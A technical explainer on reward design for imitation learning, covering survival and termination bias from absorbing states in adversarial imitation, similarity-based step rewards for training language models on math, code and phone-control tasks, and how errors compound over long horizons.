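The incentive disappears if the agent keeps earning 1 per step in the absorbing state after a demonstrated ending. The expert's return then rises to 2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 10, the maximum, while the loop's return stays at 7.01.

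The example is constructed, and many real tasks have no such easy way back to the start. It also doesn't contradict Ciosek's guarantee for the indicator reward, which assumes a task that never ends. If the chain restarted at s1 instead of ending, an agent that always went forward would earn 1 per step, and an agent that followed the loop would earn only two-thirds of that.

Looping earns more reward than finishing only if the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) calculate the threshold for an agent that follows the expert up to the last step and then alternates between an unrewarded action and a rewarded one. Finishing earns one reward of R, while alternating earns γR/(1 − γ²), which is larger when the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.618. Most discount factors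 used in practice are close to 1.

### When bias passes for imitation

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified the problem in adversarial imitation, although work on reinforcement learning had described similar loops in 1999. The reward commonly used in GAIL, −log(1 − D), is always positive. In the paper's smallest example, the expert completes a task in two steps, while the agent goes back once and takes four. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns more only if the reward for the first step is less than about 2% of the reward for the last. The best possible classifier for this agent gives D = ½ for the first step and D = ⅔ for the last. The rewards are then 0.69 and 1.10, a ratio of 63%, so training the classifier perfectly doesn't remove the incentive to loop.

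Replacing the classifier with one that always output 0.5 gave the agent a reward of 0.69 per step, whatever it did. With no demonstrations, the agent scored about 1,000 on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. This was roughly a third of the expert's score and more than a behavioural clone achieved. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward is enough to teach it to stay upright. On a simulated arm that had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible, the same positive reward function failed completely, even with a trained classifier and 600 human demonstrations.

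A high score is therefore weak evidence of imitation if the reward's bias suits the task. This probably explains why uncorrected GAIL beat SQIL on Breakout and Lunar Lander. Reddy and colleagues gave GAIL an always-positive reward on Breakout, where the aim is to stay alive, and an always-negative one on Lunar Lander, where the aim is to land, so it was "accidentally biased in the right way".

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) found the same effect in a large comparison. In tasks with episodes of varying length, the positive reward did much better than the alternatives when the agent received no reward after the episode ended. This advantage disappeared when the absorbing state had its own reward.

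*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tasks designed to expose the bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. The true reward at every step is 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should continue, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode. The agents learn from an optimal expert and never see these rewards. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+, so testing on either task alone would have made a biased implementation look sound.

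### Positive, negative and neutral rewards in grid worlds

Jena and colleagues compared the signs directly in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only success ends the episode. In the other three, failure can end it too. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, though only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, even if it hasn't opened the red one first. DistShift ends if the agent touches lava.

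The neutral reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for steps the classifier attributes to the expert and negative for the rest. The table gives success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
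| Negative, untrained classifier | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the positive reward, episodes always ran to the time limit. In Empty, the agent learned the task perfectly from a constant penalty without any demonstrations, so the success of the trained negative reward there is not evidence of imitation. In GoToDoor, the negative reward produced shorter episodes than the neutral one but slightly fewer successes, as we would expect if the agent sometimes went to the nearest door.

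The positive reward clearly failed. It is less certain that the neutral reward is better than the negative one, because 0.97 versus 0.93 is a difference of about two episodes in 60, and there were only three training runs.

### Paying the agent after the end

The remedies differ in how they treat an ending that the expert would avoid. We can compare them by adding a pit next to s1 in the chain. The agent enters the pit by taking one step that the expert never demonstrated, and the episode ends.

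| Rewards for demonstrated and other steps | Reward per step after the end | Finish | Loop | Pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 2.71 | 7.01 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 2.71 | 4.02 | −1 |
| 0 and −1 | 0 | 0 | −2.99 | −1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 after any ending | 10 | 7.01 | 9 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 after the demonstrated ending only | 10 | 7.01 | 0 |

Kostrikov and colleagues' method, DAC, adds an explicit absorbing state to the end of every expert and agent episode. An extra input marks this state, and all its other inputs are zero. The classifier can then learn whether the expert tends to end up there, and the agent receives the corresponding reward for as long as it would have stayed. With this change, the simulated arm quickly learned its tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations.

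The weakness is that all endings lead to the same state. If the expert's episodes end in success, the absorbing state earns a high reward however the agent got there. In the fourth row of the table, jumping into the pit earns 9, almost as much as finishing and more than looping. Jena and colleagues' results fit this explanation. An agent trained with the learned absorbing reward succeeded in 26% of GoToDoor episodes, about what it would get by picking one of the four doors at random. But they used their own version of DAC with a different learning algorithm, and it was slow to converge, so incomplete training may account for some of the shortfall. They also note that adding a state requires access to the environment's code, which isn't always available.

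With a fixed rule, the designer can avoid the shared ending by giving each kind of ending its own absorbing state and rewarding only those that appear in the demonstrations (last row of the table). The designer must know which endings are different, and a camera image of a robot next to an obstacle may not make that clear.

### Computing the value of the end

LS-IQ uses fixed rewards of 1 for the expert's steps and −1 for the agent's, so it needs no network to estimate the absorbing state's value. A constant reward r received forever has a discounted sum of r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, Al-Hafez and colleagues therefore assign the absorbing state a value of 100 after an expert's episode and −100 after an agent's.

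Without this correction, an agent that earns −1 per step can limit its losses by ending the episode badly. Crashing at once gives a return of −1, while continuing for ten more steps gives about −9.6. With the correction, crashing gives −100. The agent also receives −100 when it ends an episode successfully, but the demonstrations contribute +100 for the same step, so the two cancel out when imitation is perfect.

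Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the correction on a task where a point had to reach the middle of a square without entering a red area. Entering it ended the episode, and the expert never did. The agent didn't reach the goal consistently under IQ-Learn's convention that the end of an episode has a value of zero, but it solved the task with the corrected value.

Kostrikov and colleagues had tried the same formula in DAC and found it much less stable than letting the value function learn the total. The results probably differ because DAC's reward for the absorbing state changes during training, while LS-IQ's rewards are constant and keep its terminal values fixed. At γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies the absorbing state's reward by 99, so a small change in DAC's classifier causes a large jump in the value of ending an episode.

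### Rewards centred on zero, or below it

A neutral reward needs no extra state. Jena and colleagues argue that it always makes the expert's path better than looping, because the penalty for an undemonstrated step equals the reward for a demonstrated one. Their proof assumes that the agent must take one undemonstrated step for each demonstrated step. In the chain, a single step back lets the agent repeat two demonstrated steps, so the loop's discounted return is (1 + 0.9 − 0.81)/0.271 = 4.02, which is higher than the return from finishing. The penalty for going back would have to exceed about 1.44 to remove the incentive to loop. If the agent has to go back through u, it takes two undemonstrated steps per round and the loop's return falls to 1.05, so the neutral reward works.

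Neutral rewards can also cause early termination in adversarial imitation. At the start of training, the classifier easily recognises the agent's steps, so nearly all rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six control tasks. The table gives results for the three used above, where 0 means no return and 1 means the expert's level.

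| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Negative | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

All three rewards work on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length. In the other tasks, a fall ends the episode, and only the positive reward works well. Wang takes this as support for the positive reward, but survival bias would produce the same pattern. When *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* gave the absorbing state its own reward, the neutral formula did best with demonstrations from trained agents, and the positive one with human demonstrations.

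A simpler option is to subtract a constant so that no reward is above zero. In the chain, subtracting 1 from every indicator reward gives finishing a return of 0 and the loop a return of −2.99. This is equivalent to giving a reward of 1 per step after any ending, since all three returns are exactly 10 lower than under that scheme. It therefore has the same weakness with the pit: an agent that would make two mistakes on the path loses more by staying on it than the one point it would lose by jumping in.

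An always-negative reward is safest when only success can end an episode. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) give the reinforcement learning baselines in their robot manipulation tests a constant reward of −1 to encourage the robot to finish as quickly as possible. The simulator's success signal triggers the absorbing state, so the robot has little chance of increasing its return by ending an episode without succeeding.

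### Fixing the length of every episode

If all episodes have the same length, the agent can't gain by ending one sooner or later. The documentation for the imitation library warns against environments with variable-length episodes for this kind of training. Fixed lengths slow learning, however, because the agent has to simulate steps where the outcome is already settled, which early endings normally cut out.

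Making every episode the same length isn't enough if the rule gives no reward for the steps after success. Suppose every episode in the chain lasts ten steps and there is no discounting. An agent that finishes and waits gets a total reward of 3, while an agent that loops gets 7. If the demonstrations also include the waiting steps, the agent that finishes and waits gets 10.

### SQIL's zero at the end

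SQIL has no learned reward to extend to the absorbing state, so it implicitly leaves the value there at zero. Reddy and colleagues argue that this did little harm, because SQIL worked both in tasks where ending is always bad, such as walking without falling, and in tasks where success ends the episode, such as Lunar Lander. They didn't compare zero with any other terminal reward, so their results show only that zero was good enough for those tasks. Lunar Lander may also offer few ways to collect reward by looping, because the craft would have to climb again, without reward, before it could repeat a demonstrated descent.

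In the chain, SQIL's reward decay weakens the incentive to loop but doesn't remove it. If the agent loops forever and λ = 1, the effective reward for each of its two forward steps falls to 0.5, while the final step, which it never takes, keeps a reward of 1. The discounted return is then 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.76 for finishing and 0.95/0.271 = 3.51 for looping.

### A drone that flew too close to the trees

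*RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) is a system that steers a fast drone around obstacles using depth images. The researchers started from LS-IQ, with absorbing rewards of 2 and −2, and ended training episodes when the drone reached its goal or hit something. They report that training was unstable because the agent received high rewards on reaching terminal states even when it was dangerously close to obstacles.

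They lowered the maximum absorbing reward to 0 and kept the minimum at −2. They also calculated the terminal value with the formula above, whereas their LS-IQ baseline estimated it with the network. Both systems otherwise used the same networks and settings. The table gives the average distance flown over 30 simulated flights towards a goal 60 metres away.

| Forest density | LS-IQ | RAPID |
|---|---|---|
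| One tree per 80 m² | 40 m | 64 m |
| One tree per 50 m² | 30 m | 60 m |
| One tree per 30 m² | 20 m | 56 m |
| One tree per 25 m² | 19 m | 40 m |

Distances above 60 metres include detours. This is a large improvement from changing only the end of the episode. Because Kim and colleagues changed the reward and the calculation together, the comparison can't separate their effects. The lower maximum also builds in the knowledge that, in this task, avoiding collisions matters more than reaching a terminal state.

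### How to check a new task

The following checks need little more than the demonstrations and a simulator:

1. **List the endings.** Separate success, failure and interruption by an outside time limit. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* calls the last of these truncation and notes that older versions of its software reported all endings with the same signal. A truncated episode hasn't reached an absorbing state, so it shouldn't receive a terminal reward.
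2. **Calculate three returns.** Using the intended rule and discount factor, compare a complete demonstration with the best loop you can find and with the quickest way to end the episode. If the demonstration doesn't earn the most, change the rule before training.
3. **Train on a constant.** Replace the agreement reward with a constant of the same sign and ignore the demonstrations. If the agent does well at the task, a good score with the real rule is not evidence of imitation.
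4. **Run both EarlyTerm tasks.** They are small enough to run quickly, and they can reveal a bias in the software that the formula doesn't show.
5. **Track how episodes end.** Episodes that run to the time limit when the expert's don't suggest survival bias. Episodes shorter than the expert's, with few successes, suggest termination bias. With an indicator reward, also compare the agent's return with that of a demonstration from the same start. In the chain, a perfect copy earns 2.71, so a return of 7.01 would be a warning sign.

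## Matching expert steps in language-model training

Language models can also learn from agreement rewards. The demonstration is a written solution to a problem or a recording of someone using a computer, and each action is a piece of text, such as a line of algebra, a command, or a click written as coordinates. Most of the methods below train on one recorded step at a time. Each episode then has only one decision, so the model can't collect extra reward by looping or avoid further penalties by ending early. Comparing the model's action with the expert's is difficult because similar text can differ in meaning, and the same meaning can be written in different ways.

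### Cutting a demonstration into steps

In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) cut each written solution into numbered steps and train a model to produce the next one. Suppose the problem is to solve 2x + 4 = 10, and the expert's solution has three steps: "2x=6", "x=6/2" and "The answer is 3". The first training example contains only the problem, and the model should write "2x=6". The second also includes "2x=6", and the model should write "x=6/2". A solution with N steps gives N − 1 examples, because the last step is never a target.

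Before each step, the model can write any amount of its own reasoning between two markers that separate it from the step. The reward depends only on the step, so the model can reach "x=6/2" through any reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on an expert's full reasoning would instead train the model to reproduce that reasoning word for word.

This is still recorded-state training because every example starts from the expert's earlier steps. Within a single response, though, the model continues from its own words, so it can learn to correct its reasoning before committing to a step.

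Solutions rarely come divided into clear steps, so Deng and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite them as numbered steps with short titles such as "Isolate x". They discarded any that failed a format check. Adding the next step's title to the prompt improved performance further. The title shows the model what the expert did next, so the model is less likely to lose reward for choosing another valid approach. Recordings of computer use need less preparation because each click or command is already a separate step.

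### Comparing several answers to one prompt

Most of these methods use Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It handles each prompt as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight.
2. The reward rule scores each answer separately.
3. The algorithm turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
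4. It makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

To keep each update small, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ of a token's new probability to its old one and maximises

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

where clip limits ρ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% brings no further benefit. GRPO doesn't need a network that estimates Q-values, because the group's average reward serves as the standard of comparison.

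Adding the same number to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Rewards of 1 and 0 are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0 and −1 here, although choosing between them could reverse which behaviour is best in episodes of variable length.

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This limits outcome rewards on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in only about 8% of groups of eight, rising to about 34% if it solves the problem 5% of the time. Even when all eight answers are wrong, an agreement reward can still rank them by how close they are to the expert's step.

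### Scoring a step by its wording

Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL), the method of Deng and colleagues, measures closeness with a standard text-comparison function from the programming language Python:

R = 2M / T

T is the combined length of the two texts, and M is the total length of the matching parts. To compute M, the function finds the longest run that occurs in both texts, then repeats the search on either side of it. R is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common. An answer that breaks the required format gets −1 instead.

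Suppose the expert wrote "x=6/2" and the model produces a group of four answers. Counting characters gives these scores:

| Model's step | Correct? | M | T | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x=6/2 | yes | 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| x=6/3 | no | 4 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| x=3 | yes | 2 | 8 | 0.50 | −0.48 |
| y=7 | no | 1 | 8 | 0.25 | −1.36 |

The wrong answer "x=6/3" scores 0.8 because it differs from the expert's step by one character. The correct answer "x=3" scores 0.5 because it shares only "x=" with that step. GRPO then makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. If the fourth answer had broken the format and received −1, the advantage of "x=3" would have been 0.22, so whether GRPO makes an answer more likely also depends on the other answers in its group.

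Longer steps have the same problem, since one wrong digit in a step of 100 characters lowers the score by only 0.01, although it may ruin the solution. A step half as long as the expert's also can't score above 2/3, however good it is.

The score measures surface similarity, so it is useful only if right answers generally resemble the expert's more than wrong ones do. This is plausible for algebra, where writing the same line as the expert usually requires the right numbers. It is less plausible where a correct step can be phrased in many ways. Deng and colleagues leave a comparison of similarity functions to future work.

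SRL also filters its training examples, keeping one only if the standard deviation of its group's rewards exceeds a threshold. Deng and colleagues explain that nearly equal rewards carry little information. GRPO's scaling is another reason to filter. If four answers score 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a trivial difference in wording causes a full-sized update. The filter removes such groups, but it may also remove groups whose answers differ only in an important digit. If half the answers get one digit wrong in a 100-character step, the standard deviation is 0.005.

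### Results on competition mathematics

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 hard problems. The demonstrations came from DeepSeek R1, a stronger language model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 32 attempts per question for the three competitions (AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25). The reported average also includes one deterministic run on each competition.

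| Training | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 | Minerva Math | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.3 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 34.9 | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the full reasoning | 26.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 20.2 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions only | 36.2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 31.6 | 16.3 |
| Outcome rewards | 52.0 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 33.8 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions, then outcome rewards | 37.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 30.1 | 17.4 |
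| Outcome rewards from partial expert solutions | 52.5 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 35.3 | 26.6 |
| SRL | 51.5 | 13.2 | 7.1 | 36.4 | 27.6 |
| SRL, then outcome rewards | 52.1 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 36.4 | 28.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning substantially reduced performance, and training with outcome rewards afterwards recovered little of it. Deng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on long, difficult demonstrations. The amount of data probably matters too, since Wu and colleagues saw a small improvement when they fine-tuned a smaller model on 100,000 solutions.

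SRL avoided this damage and improved on the original model, but probably by less than the reported 3.0 points. Its seven scores average 26.9, not the reported 27.6, while the other averages in the table match their scores. The deterministic runs are also noisy, because an AIME competition has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Without those runs, the average is 25.6 for the original model, 26.1 for outcome rewards, 27.1 for SRL, and 27.6 for SRL followed by outcome rewards. The ranking is the same, but the differences are small, and on AIME25 SRL alone did no better than the original model.

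Practising from the expert's intermediate steps may help whatever the reward, so some of the gain may not come from the similarity reward. R³, in the sixth row of the table, starts the model near the end of an expert solution, rewards it only for a correct final answer, and gradually moves the starting point back. It doesn't measure similarity, yet its average is within about a point of SRL's.

The ablation on step size is similarly ambiguous. When the model wrote a complete solution and received one similarity score for all of it, the average was 25.9, above outcome rewards (24.5) but below step-by-step SRL. Shorter steps helped on AIME24 and Minerva Math but not on AMC23. However, a model that writes the whole solution also never starts from the expert's partial work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size.

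The filter made a larger difference. Without it, SRL averaged 24.7, practically the same as the original model, so the similarity score was not enough by itself. The filter doesn't give SRL an unfair advantage in the main comparison, because Deng and colleagues applied a corresponding filter to outcome rewards, discarding groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong.

Outcome rewards did not change the original model's average but added 0.7 points after SRL, or 1.4 if SRL's average is actually 26.9. This is consistent with training on groups of answers, since more groups contain a correct answer to learn from once the model solves hard problems a little more often. The combination also raised the average of a 3-billion-parameter model from 16.4 to 19.5, compared with 17.7 for outcome rewards alone. Outcome rewards can also correct some of SRL's errors, because they give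 "x=3" full credit if it leads to the right answer.

### Software engineering

The same method works for programming agents. Deng and colleagues took 5,000 recordings in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fixed a bug in a software project, and split them into 134,000 steps. Each prompt contained the expert's last two commands and their results. The model being trained then wrote its own reasoning and a command, and the similarity score compared only the command with the expert's.

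Training started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model already specialised for programming. The table shows the percentage of real faults in the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark that each model repaired.

| Model | Given the files to repair | Has to find the files itself |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| SWE-Gym-7B (supervised fine-tuning) | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| SRL | 14.8 | 8.6 |

SRL did clearly better, although it still failed on more than 90% of faults when it had to find the files itself. The gain can't come only from copying the format of the recordings, because training rewarded individual commands and the test requires a finished repair. Better data may explain part of SRL's lead over SWE-Gym-7B. Deng and colleagues call that comparison direct and fair because both models started from the same base, but SWE-Gym-7B learned from different recordings, made before Claude 3.7 Sonnet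 existed.

### Ordinary text as a demonstration

SRL needs expert solutions, but any text can serve as a demonstration. The text so far is the state, the next word or sentence is the action, and its author is the expert. Nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the correct action.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) use this idea in Reinforcement Pre-Training. Language models normally learn to predict the next token directly, but here the model reasons about what might come next before guessing. The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. This is an indicator reward on recorded states. If the text reads "Electric force grows with charge size", a model given the text through "charge" gets 1 for "size" and 0 for "magnitude", although both make sense. The model may guess several tokens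 at once, but a longer guess gets no extra reward and is more likely to be wrong.

The experiments used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions rather than general web text. Many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so a small model picked out the positions where its predictions were uncertain. The main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, then trained with GRPO for 1,000 updates, each with 256 positions and eight answers per position. The run produced about two million passages of reasoning for at most 256,000 target tokens, fewer tokens than a large conventional pre-training run typically covers in a single update.

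The table shows the percentage of next tokens the model predicted correctly in unseen solutions, with positions sorted by how uncertain the original model was at each one.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, predicting directly | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Original, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After Reinforcement Pre-Training, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

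The original model could barely do the task when it had to reason first, so it mostly learned how to do the task at all. The benefit over direct prediction is three to four percentage points, enough to match a model more than twice the size.

The training also helped with other tasks. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. On 200 problems with checkable answers, the trained model scored 56.3% and the original 51.2%. Further training with outcome rewards raised these scores to 58.3% and 52.7%. The two increases are similar, so the main benefit was a better starting point. When Dong and colleagues instead continued ordinary next-token training on the same solutions, the score fell to 10.7%. As in the mathematics experiments with SRL, direct imitation of written solutions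 harmed a model that could already reason.

Exact matching suits single tokens but not whole sentences, which writers can phrase in many ways. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a second language model to judge whether a predicted sentence means the same as the real one. The model being trained either predicts the next sentence from the text before it or fills in a missing sentence from the text on both sides. Using a judge makes the reward a learned one, although training the model doesn't change the judge.

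The first version of the reward required the prediction to have the same content as exactly one sentence. This worked poorly because sentences vary widely in how much they contain, from a single formula to the solution to a whole subproblem. The final version gives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the beginning of the following text in meaning, however many sentences the match covers. This change led to longer reasoning and better results on mathematics.

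The table shows the percentage of AIME problems that Qwen3-4B-Base solved per attempt. All versions first had supervised training in following instructions.

| Further training | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| Next-sentence rewards | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Outcome rewards | 27.6 | 27.7 |
| Next-sentence rewards, then outcome rewards | 29.9 | 29.0 |

Next-sentence rewards did nearly as well as outcome rewards, and the combination did best. But the training text included selected mathematical questions and answers, so the result isn't purely about ordinary prose. Gains on general tests varied. The same model improved from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 16.7% to 28.3% on GPQA-Diamond, but random guessing among its four options would score 25%. These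 comparisons also don't include a model trained for the same computing time on ordinary next-token prediction, so they don't show how much the reward itself contributed.

### Learning the reward instead

Other methods keep learning the reward while the model trains. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) proposes RARO, in which a critic compares the expert's answer with the model's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The model earns a reward if the critic picks its answer and a smaller one for a tie. Because the critic reasons about whole answers, it can in principle recognise that "x=3" is as good as "x=6/2", and it can judge work that has no checkable answer. With GPT-5 as the final judge, poems by a 7-billion-parameter model beat the expert's 25.0% of the time, up from 5.9% with supervised fine-tuning. On mathematics the same model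 scored 57.5%, compared with 42.3% for fine-tuning and 66.2% for outcome rewards. However, training is more delicate. With a smaller model, removing any one of five components, such as the tie option or the store of past answers, reduced accuracy from 41.3% to between 35.4% and 39.4%, while fine-tuning scored 35.7%. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar trade-off. The best version of its learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, and the same reward can also rank finished answers and locate errors in them. But on school mathematics, one model scored 85.8% with a reward based on the end of the answer and only 38.4% with a separate reward for every token, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning.

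### Clicks, swipes and typed text

Agents that operate phones and computers usually learn from fixed rules. Their actions have a clear structure, with a type such as "click" or "scroll" and often a value such as a position or some text, so a rule can compare each part separately. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiconAgent*, give a typical example. The model receives an instruction, the current screenshot and the last two recorded steps, then writes its reasoning and an action. Its reward is the sum of three terms: one for following the required format, one for choosing the same type of action as the expert, and one for the value. The value term depends on the action:

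| Action | Reward for the value |
|---|---|
| Click | 1 − d, where d is the distance from the expert's click |
| Typing text or naming an app | 1 if the overlap with the expert's text (F1) is above 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Scroll | 1 if the direction is the same, otherwise 0 |
| Going back, and other actions without a value | 1 if the action type is correct |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's words that appear in the expert's text and the share of the expert's words that appear in the agent's. If the expert typed "flights to Delhi" and the agent types "flights to Brussels", both shares are 2/3, so F1 is 0.67 and the agent gets the full reward despite typing the wrong city. Click distances can be just as misleading. If d is a fraction of the screen's width, hitting a key next to the correct one on a phone keyboard with ten keys per row still earns 0.9.

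*Step-GUI Technical Report* (GELab-Team, 2025) uses a click reward that falls off much more sharply:

r = exp(−(δx⁴ + δy⁴))

Here δx and δy are the horizontal and vertical errors, each divided by a chosen tolerance. For a purely horizontal error, the reward is 0.94 at half the tolerance, 0.37 at the full tolerance and 0.006 at one and a half times the tolerance. If the tolerance suits the size of the buttons, small errors inside a button barely reduce the reward, and a click on the next button receives almost none. For typed text, the system replaces word overlap with a score from another language model. This score could distinguish Delhi from Brussels, but it is no longer a fixed rule.

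*HyMobileAgent* (Hy Vision Team, 2026) explains why such rewards may work better than supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning penalises any departure from the recorded coordinates, even if the click lands on the same button. For the separate task of locating an item on the screen, the system gives a reward of 1 for any point inside the item's box and 0 for any point outside it. For complete actions, the reward is a weighted sum of scores for the action's type and value, but it is 0 if the type is wrong, so an agent that presses and holds in the right place when it should have tapped gets no partial credit.

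The weights in such a sum are hard to choose. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (SeerRay Team, 2026) avoids them by running a series of checks and stopping at the first failure. An answer gets −1 if the software can't read it, −0.5 if it fails a later check, and 1 if it passes them all. If every answer in a group is readable, only the last two rewards are possible, and GRPO-style scaling makes them equivalent to 0 and 1. This is close to an indicator reward, with no credit for near misses. Unlike SRL, this system also checks the reasoning, using a language model to judge whether it fits the situation and agrees with the action.

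GRPO's scaling also affects the summed rewards. Once all eight answers have the right format and action type, those two terms are the same for every answer and cancel out, so only the value term affects training. Training therefore moves from format to action type to value as the model improves, without a schedule.

Zhou and colleagues compare fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two sets of recorded phone tasks. The table shows the percentage of steps on which the model's action counted as correct. GUI-R1 is an earlier family of agents trained with similar rules.

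| Model | Training | AndroidControl-High | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | Fine-tuning | 41.2 | 27.3 |
| GUI-R1-3B | Reinforcement learning | 46.6 | 41.3 |
| GUI-R1-7B | Fine-tuning | 48.1 | 34.4 |
| GUI-R1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 51.7 | 38.8 |
| HiconAgent-3B | Reinforcement learning | 52.4 | 50.1 |

Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning every time, by about 4 to 14 points. HiconAgent's further lead comes from its main innovation, how it uses past screenshots and actions, rather than from its reward. With the same reward but without this innovation, it scored 44.9% and 43.2%.

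These scores also measure nearly the same thing as the reward, agreement with a recorded step, which does not guarantee that an agent can finish a task. *HyMobileAgent* and *Xiaomi-GUI-0* therefore both add a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the agent carries out whole tasks on real or simulated devices. *HyMobileAgent* bases the reward for this stage on a list of conditions for each task, all of which the agent must meet to succeed. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) skips step rewards. It clones an expert, then trains with rewards from the environment, and uses further supervision from the expert mainly to preserve the quality of the agent's language. Its agents, with at most 50 million parameters, outperformed much larger experts in two of three environments.

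## How agreement rewards behave as tasks get longer

An agent that matches the expert on most steps can still fail most long tasks. If it matches the expert on 95% of steps and any mistake ruins the task, it completes about 60% of ten-step tasks but only 8% of fifty-step ones. Whether the failure rate grows this fast depends on what the agent does after a mistake, which depends on whether it has trained in the states that mistakes lead to.

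### Why losses can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose a task has a horizon of H, meaning H decisions, each step costs at most 1, and the agent disagrees with a deterministic expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The agent's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε, a classic bound that Ross and colleagues restate.

Rajaraman and colleagues give a short informal derivation. Until its first mistake, the agent is in states the expert also visits, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). After that, the agent may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and ε tells us nothing about its behaviour there. In the worst case, it pays the full cost on that step and on every later one, H − t + 1 in total. The expected loss is therefore

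Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1)

None of the H terms exceeds Hε, so the sum is at most H²ε. With ε = 0.01, it comes to the following:

| Horizon | Worst-case loss | Loss if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1.97 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 7.23 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1.0 |

Doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 nearly quadruples the worst-case loss. The growth slows near a horizon of 100 because the agent can't lose more than 100.

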